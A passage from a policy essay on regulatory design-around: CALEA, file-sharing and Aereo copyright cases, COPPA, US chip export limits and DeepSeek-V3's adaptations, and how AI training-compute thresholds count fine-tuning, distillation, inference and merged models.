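But this does not show that CALEA caused the intrusions or that the hackers entered through wiretap equipment. PhoneArena's *AT&T, T-Mobile, and Verizon users will be uneasy* attributes the attacks to common vulnerabilities and avoidable weaknesses. Telephone companies also need call records to bill customers and location data to connect mobile calls, so a network without wiretap equipment would still hold much of what the hackers wanted. The Greek case is better evidence for the engineers' argument because the attackers there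 used the interception function itself.

The intrusions also exposed a disagreement over how much security CALEA requires. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that the act required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access and interception, according to TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted Order on Reconsideration Rescinding the CALEA Declaratory Ruling* (2025). In November the FCC (2025) withdrew the ruling, saying that it had misread the law. According to TechSpot, Chairman Brendan Carr argued that Congress had meant to guarantee lawful interception, not to regulate the security of whole networks. Commissioner Anna Gomez drew the opposite lesson from Salt Typhoon, complaining in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025) that companies had few incentives to fix the weaknesses behind it.

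CALEA preserved police access on the networks it covered. This mainly benefited investigators and the public they protect, while subscribers bore any added security risk. Readable reasoning would also give overseers a built-in way to inspect a model, but it differs from a wiretap in two ways. A wiretap copies what the callers said, whereas a model's written reasoning may not match the computation that produced its answer. A developer can also read its own model's reasoning without opening a path into a public network.

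### Napster and its successors

File sharing is the clearest example of engineers redesigning a product in response to a court's reasoning. *When Code Isn't Law* (Wu, 2003) compares the programmer to a tax lawyer who looks for gaps between a law's aims and its practical limits. In its basic model, which resembles the one used for cars, people obey a law until avoiding it becomes cheaper, as when a driver buys a radar detector.

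Copyright owners had traditionally enforced their rights against publishers, record companies and other distributors. Suing every person who copied a song at home would have been expensive and unpopular. An early music service, My.MP3, stored songs on its own servers and was easy to sue. Napster, launched in 1999, left the songs on users' computers but kept a central index. Users searched the index for a song and downloaded it directly from another user's computer.

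Napster's index made the service fast enough for tens of millions of users, but it also made the company liable for what those users did. Record companies sent Napster lists of infringing files, and the courts found that it knew about the files and could block the users who supplied them. That knowledge and control helped establish its liability under the legal doctrines of the time.

Gnutella's programmers removed the index. Each computer passed a search on to the computers connected to it, which passed it further. Closing any one company would not stop the network, but the design performed badly. The network crashed in July 2000 and was unusable for more than a month. Wu cites a 2000 study in which almost 70% of users shared no files, while the top 1% of sharing computers returned nearly half of all responses.

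FastTrack, the technology behind KaZaA and Grokster, restored some hierarchy by giving indexing work to users' faster computers, called supernodes. A search went to a supernode, which checked its own index and could ask other supernodes. This was far more efficient than early Gnutella, and by late 2001 the network had two to four million people online at a time. The companies distributing the software still did not see which files users exchanged.

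The redesign worked in court at first. A district judge observed in 2003 that users could keep sharing files with little interruption even if Grokster or StreamCast, which distributed the Morpheus software, shut down all its computers. An appeals court agreed in 2004 that the companies lacked the necessary knowledge and control. Wu had doubted that the ruling would last, partly because file sharing looked more like a replacement for music sales than the video recorder had for films.

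In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the decision. Justice Souter's majority opinion, available from WIPO, held that a company is liable if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement and shows that aim through its words or actions. The evidence included advertisements aimed at former Napster users, advertising revenue that rose as copying increased, and the failure to try to filter copyrighted files. The Court did not declare decentralised networks unlawful, and it added that a failure to filter would not by itself make a company liable if the product had substantial lawful uses.

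On remand, the district court found that StreamCast had induced infringement. Seltzer asks in *Peer-to-Peer and Indirect Liability* whether decentralising after Napster was a sign of bad intent or sensible risk management. Decentralising could be both, which is why the companies' advertisements and emails mattered so much.

Users gained free music, and copyright owners eventually won against the software companies. The law only partly achieved its purpose, because copying moved to other networks. Record companies had already begun suing individual users in 2003, as Seltzer notes, and paid services later gave people a convenient alternative. Decentralisation provided legal protection but few other benefits for many users, and it used more network capacity and made searches worse.

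Wu did not expect the same strategy to work against most laws. Copyright depended heavily on a few distributors, and many people saw nothing wrong with copying music for friends. AI safety rules also depend on a few companies, but those companies need large data centres to train frontier models and cannot easily spread the work across millions of home computers. Wu also argues that groups too large to organise tend to avoid laws, while organised groups try to change them. Frontier developers are organised, so lobbying may be cheaper for them than redesign. A model whose weights anyone can download is a closer parallel, because the developer cannot recall every copy after release, just as Grokster could not shut down its users' network.

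### Aereo's thousands of antennas

Aereo tried to fit its service into a more favourable legal category while keeping central control. For a monthly fee, it sent broadcast television to customers over the internet without the broadcasters' permission. American copyright law gives owners the exclusive right to perform their works publicly, which includes transmitting them "to the public, by means of any device or process".

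The company relied on a 2008 appeals court ruling about a cable company's remote video recorder. The recorder stored a separate copy of a programme for each customer, and the court held that playing that copy to that customer was not a public performance. Aereo extended the idea to live television. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Broadcasting Cos., Inc., et al. v. Aereo, Inc* (2014), its system worked as follows:

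1. A customer chose a programme, and a server assigned that customer one of thousands of dime-sized antennas.
2. The antenna received the broadcast, and other equipment converted it for the internet.
3. A server saved a copy in a folder reserved for the customer.
4. After saving several seconds, the server began streaming that copy, just behind the live broadcast.

If two people watched the same programme, Aereo used two antennas and made two copies. One antenna and one copy could have served them both, but that would have looked more like a public transmission.

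The appeals court in New York accepted the design in 2013. According to the National Law Review, the court held that technical architecture mattered and noted that other companies also designed systems to avoid copyright liability. In a dissent quoted in Steptoe's *Second Circuit Affirms Judge Nathan's Denial of Television Networks' Motion*, Judge Denny Chin called the system a "sham" with no sound technical reason for so many antennas. Time Warner Cable had said it might adopt a similar system to avoid paying broadcasters.

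The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Aereo in 2014. The majority compared it with early cable companies, which put antennas on hills and sent signals to homes by wire. The Court had twice held that those companies were not performing the programmes, but Congress rewrote the law in 1976 largely to reverse those decisions. Because Aereo did much the same thing as the cable companies, with much the same result for the customer, the majority treated its separate antennas and copies as "behind-the-scenes technological differences" that did not change the legal category.

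Justice Scalia argued in dissent that Aereo's customers, not Aereo, selected and performed the programmes. He thought resemblance to cable was too vague a basis for liability. The majority tried to limit the uncertainty. Smolla (2014) points out that the majority left open how the law would apply to cloud computing and remote video recorders.

The ruling benefited broadcasters and protected the payments that Congress had meant copyright owners to receive. Aereo then applied for the licence available to cable systems, but the Copyright Office refused to process the application, and the company filed for bankruptcy in November 2014. Its customers lost a cheap way to watch television. The antennas had added cost without improving the picture, and they gave Aereo only temporary legal protection.

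### When courts look past the design

These decisions depended partly on whether the design had a use apart from its legal effect. Aereo's duplicate antennas made little engineering sense. Peer-to-peer networks saved the cost of central servers and could keep working when individual computers failed, so the Supreme Court looked for other evidence that Grokster and StreamCast intended to promote infringement. Distillation and longer reasoning in AI are closer to peer-to-peer networks, because they can save money or improve results even with no compute threshold. A court could not easily infer from the design alone that a developer was trying to evade the threshold.

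The wording of the law matters at least as much. The broadcasters could rely on the phrase "any device or process", and the FCC could extend CALEA to a service that replaced ordinary telephony. The EU's AI Act similarly lets the Commission look beyond its compute threshold, but the state laws give no such flexibility. Under those laws, a court cannot treat a model just below the threshold as a frontier model, however closely it resembles one above it.

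Looking past form makes it harder for developers to know whether they are complying. A company can calculate its training compute in advance, but it may not know whether a court will consider its product equivalent to another. Court rulings can also come late. Grokster had several years to attract users before the Supreme Court ruled, and an AI model could cause serious harm in less time.

### Duties that depend on what a company knows

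When a rule applies only if a company knows a certain fact, the company can also avoid the rule by not learning that fact. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 requires certain online services to get parental consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. It covers services aimed at children, and general services whose operators actually know they are collecting such information from a child.

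Many general services responded to COPPA by setting a minimum age of 13 and asking for a date of birth, while others did not ask. A child who entered a false date could use a product designed for adults, and the company avoided the cost of obtaining parental consent. COPPA gave parents more control on services that complied, but its knowledge requirement also gave companies an incentive to exclude children only nominally or to avoid asking their age.

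A company could less easily claim not to know that children used its service when it had advertised that fact. In 2019 Google and YouTube agreed to pay $170 million to settle allegations that YouTube had collected data from viewers of children's channels without parental consent. Regulators noted that YouTube had promoted its popularity with children to toy companies. YouTube then required video makers to say whether their videos were for children, and it limited data collection, comments and personalised advertising on those that were. This changed the product more directly than an age limit, because YouTube's duties now depended on whether the video was for children, even if YouTube did not know the viewer's age.

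Copyright law has recently moved in the other direction. In March 2026 the Supreme Court overturned a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet provider, holding that it was not liable merely because it kept serving customers after repeated notices that they were downloading music illegally. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that contributory liability now requires intent, shown by encouraging infringement or providing a service tailored to it.

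Before that ruling, a company was safest if it designed its system so that it wouldn't learn about specific infringements. It now has less reason to do so, although it may still be vicariously liable if it can supervise the infringement and profits directly from it. Internet services can also get legal protection by removing infringing material on request and having a policy to cut off repeat offenders. Justice Sotomayor warned that providers now have little reason to maintain these practices. The Congressional Research Service says the decision will make it harder to sue AI companies over infringement by their users.

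Copyright liability concerns what users do, while many AI safety duties concern what the developer's own model can do. Developers test models for commercial reasons, so they will learn about some dangers whatever the law requires. But a rule that applied only to known dangers could discourage them from running difficult or embarrassing tests. The safety frameworks required by the state AI laws reduce this problem by committing large developers to look for dangers, but they do not remove it. For example, California's deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it, and a developer with poor monitoring will discover fewer incidents.

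## Chip export limits and the models designed around them

US limits on chip exports to China are the closest observed case of a numerical rule changing AI hardware and then the design of a model. They are meant to protect national security, not to make models safer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted China's access to advanced computing because the US government feared China would use it for surveillance and military modernisation, including nuclear weapons development.

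The chip limits also reach developers indirectly because, unlike the state AI laws, they restrict the exporter and not the company that trains the model. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could therefore design products around the limits, while Chinese developers had to work with whatever chips they could still get.

### The chips Nvidia made for China

Developers train large models on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) at once. Each GPU does part of the arithmetic and constantly exchanges results with the others, so its usefulness depends on both its processing speed and the speed of its links. The October 2022 rule required a licence for chips that reached two limits:

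- a processing performance of 4,800, which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation
- a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) to and from other chips, adding both directions together.

The bureau said it would refuse most applications. But a chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia had to get under just one. It kept the processing performance of its A100 chip, cut the link to 400 GB/s, and sold it in China as the A800. It then did the same with the newer and much faster H100, whose Chinese version was called the H800. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) says the H800's link was cut from 900 to 400 GB/s "for regulatory compliance". Getting the H100 under the processing limit instead would have cut its performance by about 70%.

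The Bureau of Industry and Security later concluded that chips outside its limits could train AI models nearly as well as restricted ones. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore dropped the limit on the speed of links between chips. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says Nvidia had designed around that limit. A data-centre chip with a processing performance of at least 4,800 now needed an export licence however slow its links were.

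The revision also added limits based on performance density, which is processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without them, a buyer could have combined many small chips to match a restricted one. Chips with a performance of at least 1,600 needed a licence if their density reached 5.92. A milder tier covered less dense chips with a performance of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could send these to China if they notified the bureau first and it did not object within 25 days.

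*Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that within weeks Nvidia had samples of three new chips for China. Tom's Hardware published specifications from which we can calculate how close each chip came to the limits.

| Chip | Processing performance | Density | Link speed | Position under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 GB/s | Reaches both 2022 limits |
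| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 GB/s | Below the 2022 link limit |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 GB/s | Exceeds both 2022 limits |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 GB/s | Below the 2022 link limit |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 GB/s | Below the 2023 lines at 2,400 and 3.2 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | No dedicated link | Below the 2023 density line at 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | No dedicated link | Below the 2023 performance line at 1,600 |

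The H20 fell 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold, the L20 about 2% below the density threshold, and the L2 3.5% below the 1,600 threshold, so all three avoided even the notification requirement. Three chips are too few for the statistical test that economists used on Japanese cars, but as in Japan, the products changed when the thresholds did. Nvidia cut link speed while the rule limited it. After the bureau dropped that limit, the H20's link speed returned to 900 GB/s, as Guru3D noted, and Nvidia instead cut processing power to about 15% of the H100's.

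The density limit had a side effect similar to that of Japan's weight-based targets, because a company can lower a chip's density by making it larger. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) describes the H20 as a cut-down H100 built on the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon. A chip with the H20's performance but an area below 740 square millimetres would have exceeded the density limit. Reusing an existing design was probably convenient, but the rule also discouraged Nvidia from making a smaller chip that wasted less silicon.

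Neither version of the rule limited a chip's memory speed. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each one the chip has to read the model's weights and a record of the preceding text from memory. This often takes longer than the arithmetic. The H20 could read 4 terabytes per second from memory, compared with about 3.4 for the H100. Patel and colleagues estimated that one of the new chips was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models (inference). The 2023 limits therefore made the chips China could legally buy much worse for training but left them very good for inference. Less than a year later, reasoning models made inference compute considerably more valuable.

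### From thresholds to individual permission

Staying below the export limits protected Nvidia's sales only temporarily. The US government halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025). It later let Nvidia sell the H200, whose processing performance equals the H100's and is more than three times the 2023 limit. Political approval meant Nvidia did not have to redesign this chip. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

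In July 2026 a US commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. China also had to approve the imports. According to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, it cleared the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August, and Chinese-made chips dominated the market by then. On November 17, a day after the United States issued new export rules, Nvidia's acting chief executive said the company would stop selling H200s in China.

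Chinese companies could also use restricted chips by renting time on them in data centres abroad. The United States has moved to close that route too, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). By late 2026, access depended more on what two governments would permit than on published numerical limits that Nvidia could design chips to meet.

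### How DeepSeek adapted its model

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the design, and Zhao and colleagues at the company later explained how the hardware influenced it.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and send each token to eight of them. During training, DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over eight servers with eight GPUs each, so the GPUs constantly had to exchange tokens. Inside a server they used NVLink, the connection that Nvidia had slowed for China, which carried about 160 GB/s in each direction in practice. Between servers they used InfiniBand, which carried at most 50 GB/s per GPU.

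DeepSeek limited the slower traffic by changing how the model picks experts:

1. The model scores every expert for the token.
2. For each server, it adds up the two highest scores and selects the four servers with the highest totals.
3. It picks the best eight experts on those four servers.
4. The token travels once to each chosen server over InfiniBand, and NVLink passes it to the right GPUs inside.

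Without this limit, a token could have needed eight trips between servers. Zhao and colleagues present the limit as an adaptation to the H800. It affects the model itself, since a token may not reach an expert that would have suited it better. But the limit relieves a bottleneck in InfiniBand, not in NVLink, the connection whose speed Nvidia had cut. On an H100, NVLink would have been about nine times as fast as InfiniBand instead of four times, giving an even stronger reason to keep traffic inside a server.

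The slower NVLink reduced the number of experts that each token could reach without delay. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report calculates that NVLink could pass a token to an average of 3.2 experts per server without causing delay, or 13 experts across four servers. At the H100's full speed, the same calculation gives about seven per server. V3 sends each token to only eight experts in total, so the lower limit did not affect the choice of that number.

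Zhao and colleagues link their work to the export limits most clearly when they explain how they divided computation among GPUs. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share the arithmetic of a single layer and must exchange results before the next layer can start. The team avoided this during training because it was inefficient at the reduced NVLink speed, but still used it when running the finished model. The technical report adds that careful use of memory allowed them to train without tensor parallelism, which it calls costly. This choice affected the training process more than the resulting model.

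Communication was still a problem, because moving tokens between servers took about as long as the computation. DeepSeek therefore used a schedule called DualPipe, which gives each group of GPUs a few of the model's layers, feeds in batches of text from both ends, and has each GPU compute on one batch while data from another is in transit. DeepSeek also assigned 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to moving data, which left fewer for the model's computation. Zhao and colleagues list DualPipe among their adaptations to the H800, but the technical report says it improves efficiency even when the communication load is light. The H800's slower links made DualPipe more valuable, but a company with H100s would also have had reason to use something similar.

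The evidence that export limits drove the design is weaker for low-precision training. DeepSeek did most of V3's training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit numbers. This doubles the theoretical speed, saves memory, and halves the traffic when GPUs send tokens to the experts. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result. The unrestricted H100 can also do 8-bit arithmetic, so the technique would have saved money on that chip too. DeepSeek's engineers also had to correct rounding errors in the H800's 8-bit addition, but those errors affect the whole chip generation and weren't caused by the changes Nvidia made for China.

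### What cost alone would have produced

DeepSeek would probably have made V3's most important efficiency gains without export limits. Mixture-of-experts models existed before the 2022 rule, and DeepSeek chose the design for cheaper training, according to V3's technical report. Zhao and colleagues estimate that V3 needs about 250 billion operations to train on each token, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token, needs 2,448 billion. V3 also compresses the record it keeps of earlier text to 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for the Llama model. Any company paying for memory and electricity would want these savings. DeepSeek had already used both techniques in V2, but that model also came out after the first export limits, so the limits could still have influenced the design.

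Even some of the changes DeepSeek describes as adaptations are hard to attribute to the export limits. Zhao and colleagues say that DeepSeek gave each server eight InfiniBand cards to make up for the slower NVLink, but Nvidia's standard H100 servers also had eight. DeepSeek has not published a comparable training run on H100s, so there is no direct measurement of how much the slower link affected training or which changes it caused. Zhao and colleagues' explanations are useful evidence because they made the decisions, but engineers may describe an ordinary efficiency improvement as a response to a constraint.

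The number of chips may have mattered more than their speed. DeepSeek designed a network that could in theory connect 16,384 GPUs, but installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints", which Zhao and colleagues do not specify. The largest AI companies already had clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so DeepSeek would have had a strong reason to save computation even if each H800 had been as good as an H100.

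### Whether the savings defeated the purpose

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and reported that, in its own tests, the model performed about as well as leading closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training run cost $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, excluding earlier research and experiments. If the US government wanted to keep models of that quality out of China's reach, the export limits failed, partly because of DeepSeek's efficiency. Its engineers may also have learned methods during the chip shortage that they will keep using when they have more chips, including Chinese ones.

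DeepSeek's V3 is poor evidence against tighter limits. The company trained it on a chip that was legal to export under the 2022 rule, and the United States had banned further sales of that chip more than a year before V3 appeared. DeepSeek also published the model's weights, its methods and some of the software. American companies could use the same methods on far larger clusters, so the efficiency gains did not necessarily narrow the gap between the United States and China.

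The bureau's rules mention both goals, restricting what China can do and preserving American leadership. Better efficiency works against the first, because the same number of chips can produce a more capable model. It harms the second much less if everyone can copy the improvement. Nvidia also reduced the H800's 64-bit arithmetic performance, which probably did serve the original purpose. That arithmetic matters for scientific simulations, including those used in weapons design, but hardly at all for language models.

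DeepSeek's changes lowered V3's training compute, the measure used in AI safety laws, but none of them made the model clearly easier or harder to oversee. At 250 billion operations per token, pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, a little over a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. There is no sign that DeepSeek designed V3 with that threshold in mind.

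## Training-compute thresholds

A training-compute threshold uses the amount of computation spent on training a model as a proxy for its capabilities. DeepSeek's V3 rivalled leading closed models in the company's own tests with training compute far below the EU's threshold, which shows that the proxy can be unreliable. How much such a threshold influences design depends on which methods of building a capable model the law counts and how much the other methods cost.

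### Why legislators chose compute

In the years before these laws, researchers found that language models improve predictably when trained with more data and computation. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that this suited regulators because they could roughly forecast what a training run would produce and track the chips and electricity it needed. Only a few companies could afford the largest runs, so a rule based on scale would also leave everyone else alone.

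In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study prepared for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) give four reasons for basing thresholds on compute. It tracks capability, developers can estimate it before training, outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without seeing trade secrets, and it rises with cost. They also consider it hard to game, because a developer that trains with less compute gets a weaker model. But they limit this claim to the current way of training, and they warn that each definition of compute gives developers a reason to build architectures that comply with it technically but not with its purpose.

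President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California, New York and Illinois all adopted the same threshold. The EU set its lower threshold in the same period. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about a year and a half, so a threshold that once covered only the biggest models soon covers ordinary ones.

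### How to count the operations

For most language models, a developer can estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. The forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four.

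A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so training one with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 200 billion × 20 trillion, or 2.4 × 10^25, operations, which is more than twice the EU threshold. A mixture-of-experts model that activates only 40 billion parameters per token takes 4.8 × 10^24 operations on the same number of tokens and falls below the threshold, even if it has more parameters in total.

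The second developer's model needs only a fifth of the arithmetic, so the developer hasn't hidden anything. To get the dense model under the EU threshold without changing its architecture, the first developer would have to stop training after 8.3 trillion tokens and accept a weaker model. The mixture of experts may avoid that loss of performance, but its developer still needs enough memory for all the parameters and fast enough links to move tokens between the experts.

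The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula for large dense models. They also allow a count based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, 370,000 chip-hours on H100s at half their peak speed comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

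The Commission counts every operation equally, however many bits it uses, while the chip export rules give an 8-bit operation half the weight of a 16-bit one. DeepSeek's 8-bit training therefore made V3 cheaper without reducing its operation count under the AI Act.

None of these counts is exact. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The Commission accepts a developer's best estimate if it is accurate to within 30%, so a developer could honestly estimate 9.5 × 10^24 for a run that used 1.2 × 10^25. The 30% margin is much wider than the 1.2% band in which the developer in the earlier example would trim its run.

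### What the laws count

A developer that wants a more capable model without a larger pretraining run has several options. The table shows what each costs and how the EU guidelines and the two state laws treat it.

| Route | Main cost | EU guidelines | California, and New York as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | More training, with gains that vary by task | Count it, but not the training of separate scoring models | Count it |
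| Longer reasoning by the finished model | More computation for every answer | Do not count it | Do not count it |
| Distillation | Someone must first train a stronger model | Count the student's training and the teacher's unpublished outputs, but not the teacher's training | Do not add the teacher's training |
| Continuing from an earlier model | The old design and its limitations | Count the earlier training | Count the earlier training |
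| Merging several models' weights | Training several compatible models | Count the training of all of them | No specific rule |
| Separate models working together | Duplicated training and errors in dividing the work | Count each model separately | Count each model separately |

### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning is the substitute that the laws cover best. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, notes that post-training could now push a model over New York's threshold even if pretraining did not. This is a realistic possibility. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites reports that xAI used about as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pretraining it. He estimates that the post-training alone took roughly 10^26 operations.

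Much of this compute goes into generating attempts rather than learning from them. Suppose a model generates 100 answers of equal length and the developer trains it on the best ten. Generating takes about two operations per parameter for each token and training takes six, so generating the answers accounts for over three-quarters of the total. The Commission uses the same ratio in its example of unpublished synthetic data, and it requires the developer to count all 100 answers. Erben and colleagues describe a more extreme case, AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took around 500 times as much computation as training on it. The state laws include reinforcement learning in the total but don't specify whether that covers generating the attempts as well as training on them.

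Counting a technique's compute toward a threshold has little effect if the technique adds a lot of capability for very little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta's fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B on example answers took about 1% as much compute as pretraining. They also cite an experiment in which a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% as much compute as the original run. A developer whose pretraining ended slightly below the threshold could add either kind of training and stay below it. However, these gains were on narrow tasks, and small models seem to be less flexible across subjects than larger ones.

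### Longer reasoning

Inference compute, which none of the laws counts, can replace a good deal of pretraining. Citing work by the research organisation Epoch AI, Ord writes that a tenfold increase in inference compute can improve performance as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The gains often level off once inference compute has grown by a factor of a few hundred or a few thousand. They are largest on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and on tasks with many steps.

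Pretraining uses compute once, but longer reasoning uses more compute for every answer. Suppose the developer of the dense model above, which was trained with 2.4 × 10^25 operations, could match a model trained with five times as many by letting the smaller model write ten times as many tokens. Only the larger model would exceed the American threshold. If a normal answer is 1,000 tokens long and the larger model has more parameters and training data by the same factor, the smaller model needs about 3 × 10^15 more operations per answer than the larger one. After around 30 billion answers, this extra compute would equal the compute saved in training. A service that answers a billion questions a day would reach that number in a month.

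Using longer reasoning to avoid a threshold costs a company with a mass-market product far more than it costs someone with only a few thousand questions. Ord makes a similar point about misuse: a person seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon does not need to run a model at scale, so more models could provide that help. The threshold is therefore weakest against the rare but very large harms that the laws target.

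Longer reasoning also helps safety by slowing the spread of new capabilities. If each copy of a model needs 100 times as much compute, a company can run only a hundredth as many copies on the same chips, which would give society more time to react.

### Distillation

Distillation can produce a capable model with a low official compute count. Suppose the dense model with 200 billion parameters generates 5 trillion tokens, and a developer trains a 20-billion-parameter student on them. Training the student takes 6 × 10^23 operations, and generating the text takes another 2 × 10^24. The Commission counts both if the text is unpublished, for a total of about a quarter of the EU threshold. It doesn't count the 2.4 × 10^25 operations used to train the teacher.

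If the text is public, only the student's own 6 × 10^23 counts, because the Commission exempts the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. It does so because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. The wording appears to let a developer lower its total by publishing the data, although competitors could then train on it for free.

According to Cooley, New York's original law covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train, and any model that a developer distilled from one. The amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026 removed both the $100 million test and the coverage of distilled models, leaving a definition almost identical to California's. Removing the cost test broadened the law, but developers can now keep a model outside it by distilling that model from a larger one and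 staying below the compute threshold.

Distillation has limits as a way to stay under the thresholds. Someone has to train the teacher model, and a developer that uses more than 10^26 operations to do so is subject to the state laws for that model. The student also usually performs worse than its teacher. The gap in the laws' coverage is wider when a company distils a competitor's model, because only the competitor has exceeded the threshold.

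### Reused and combined models

A developer that builds on an earlier model saves money but must still count the compute used to train it. If the earlier model used 6 × 10^25 operations and further training uses another 5 × 10^25, the result exceeds the American threshold, though neither stage does alone. The Commission also counts the earlier training, and it treats everything a developer does after the large pretraining run as work on the same model. A different test applies when another company modifies the model.

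The Commission does not count compute used for exploratory research that leads to better training methods, or for failed experiments whose results the developer discards. A company could use far more than 10^25 operations to find an efficient training method and then train the final model with fewer than 10^25. Counting the research would be difficult because it might benefit dozens of later models, but excluding it favours companies that can afford many experiments.

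Model merging is the one case in which the EU method may count too much compute. Engineers sometimes train several versions of a model and average their weights, and the Commission adds up the training compute of all of them. Erben and colleagues object that capability does not rise in proportion to this total. They note that merging parallel branches of training is already standard at some companies. They also worry that thresholds could discourage research into methods that need a lot of compute now but might be valuable later.

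Ten specialised models of 5 × 10^24 operations each could share the work in a single product without any of them crossing the EU threshold, while a merger of the same ten would count as 5 × 10^25. Caputo regards the AI Act's focus on "models" as a growing problem because systems and agents may become more important sources of risk. Keeping the models separate has drawbacks, since each one has to learn language and general knowledge for itself, and the product must send every task to the right one. A group of models is also harder to evaluate than a single one, so a developer that chose this design to avoid the threshold would probably make oversight worse.

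### If progress no longer comes from pretraining

Caputo argued in early 2025 that nearly every major rule for advanced AI assumed that larger pretraining runs were the main source of progress. Leading companies had reportedly been disappointed with their latest large runs. Good text was also becoming scarce. One estimate put the world's total stock at 300 trillion tokens, and leading models were already using about 15 trillion. If companies moved to other methods, he expected more of them to reach the frontier by more varied routes, which would make it harder for regulators to know where to look.

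Caputo also doubted that the Commission's power to designate models below the line would make up for this. Its AI Office has limited staff and cannot test every general-purpose model, so he expected the 10^25 line to act as the cutoff in practice.

Ord distinguishes two ways inference could replace pretraining. If companies use the extra compute mainly to answer customers' questions, training compute will become a worse measure of what a product can do. If they use it internally to produce better training data, the effect on thresholds is less clear. In this case, a model reasons at length about a problem, the developer trains the next model to reach the same answer more quickly, and the process repeats. OpenAI reportedly made o3 partly in this way, using data from its predecessor, o1. The EU method counts this computation if the data is unpublished, so a threshold could still track capability.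 Ord worries that with this second path, outsiders would know less about the most advanced models, which would stay inside the companies for longer.

Neither argument requires pretraining to stop improving models. A threshold becomes less accurate whenever models gain capability without more training compute, and better data and architectures were producing such gains long before reasoning models appeared. The newer methods make this worse because companies can vary them from one product, or even one question, to the next. Ord took Grok 4's modest improvement as a sign that reinforcement learning was inefficient, but called the evidence inconclusive.

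### A cheap first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is a poor measure of risk, but argue that regulators need an inexpensive way to decide which models deserve a closer look. Erben and colleagues call compute the best available proxy before deployment and would use it only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Testing every model for dangerous capabilities would cost far more, and a small company would have to pay for the tests just to learn that the law did not apply to it.

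DeepSeek's figures give a rough idea of which developers fall below the thresholds. At the efficiency of V3's $5.6 million training run, a run at the EU threshold would cost about $15 million and one at the American threshold about $150 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. Very few start-ups or universities would reach the American threshold by accident. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the compute and revenue tests for giving California's law a clear and narrow scope, though it suggests the definition of a frontier model could be better.

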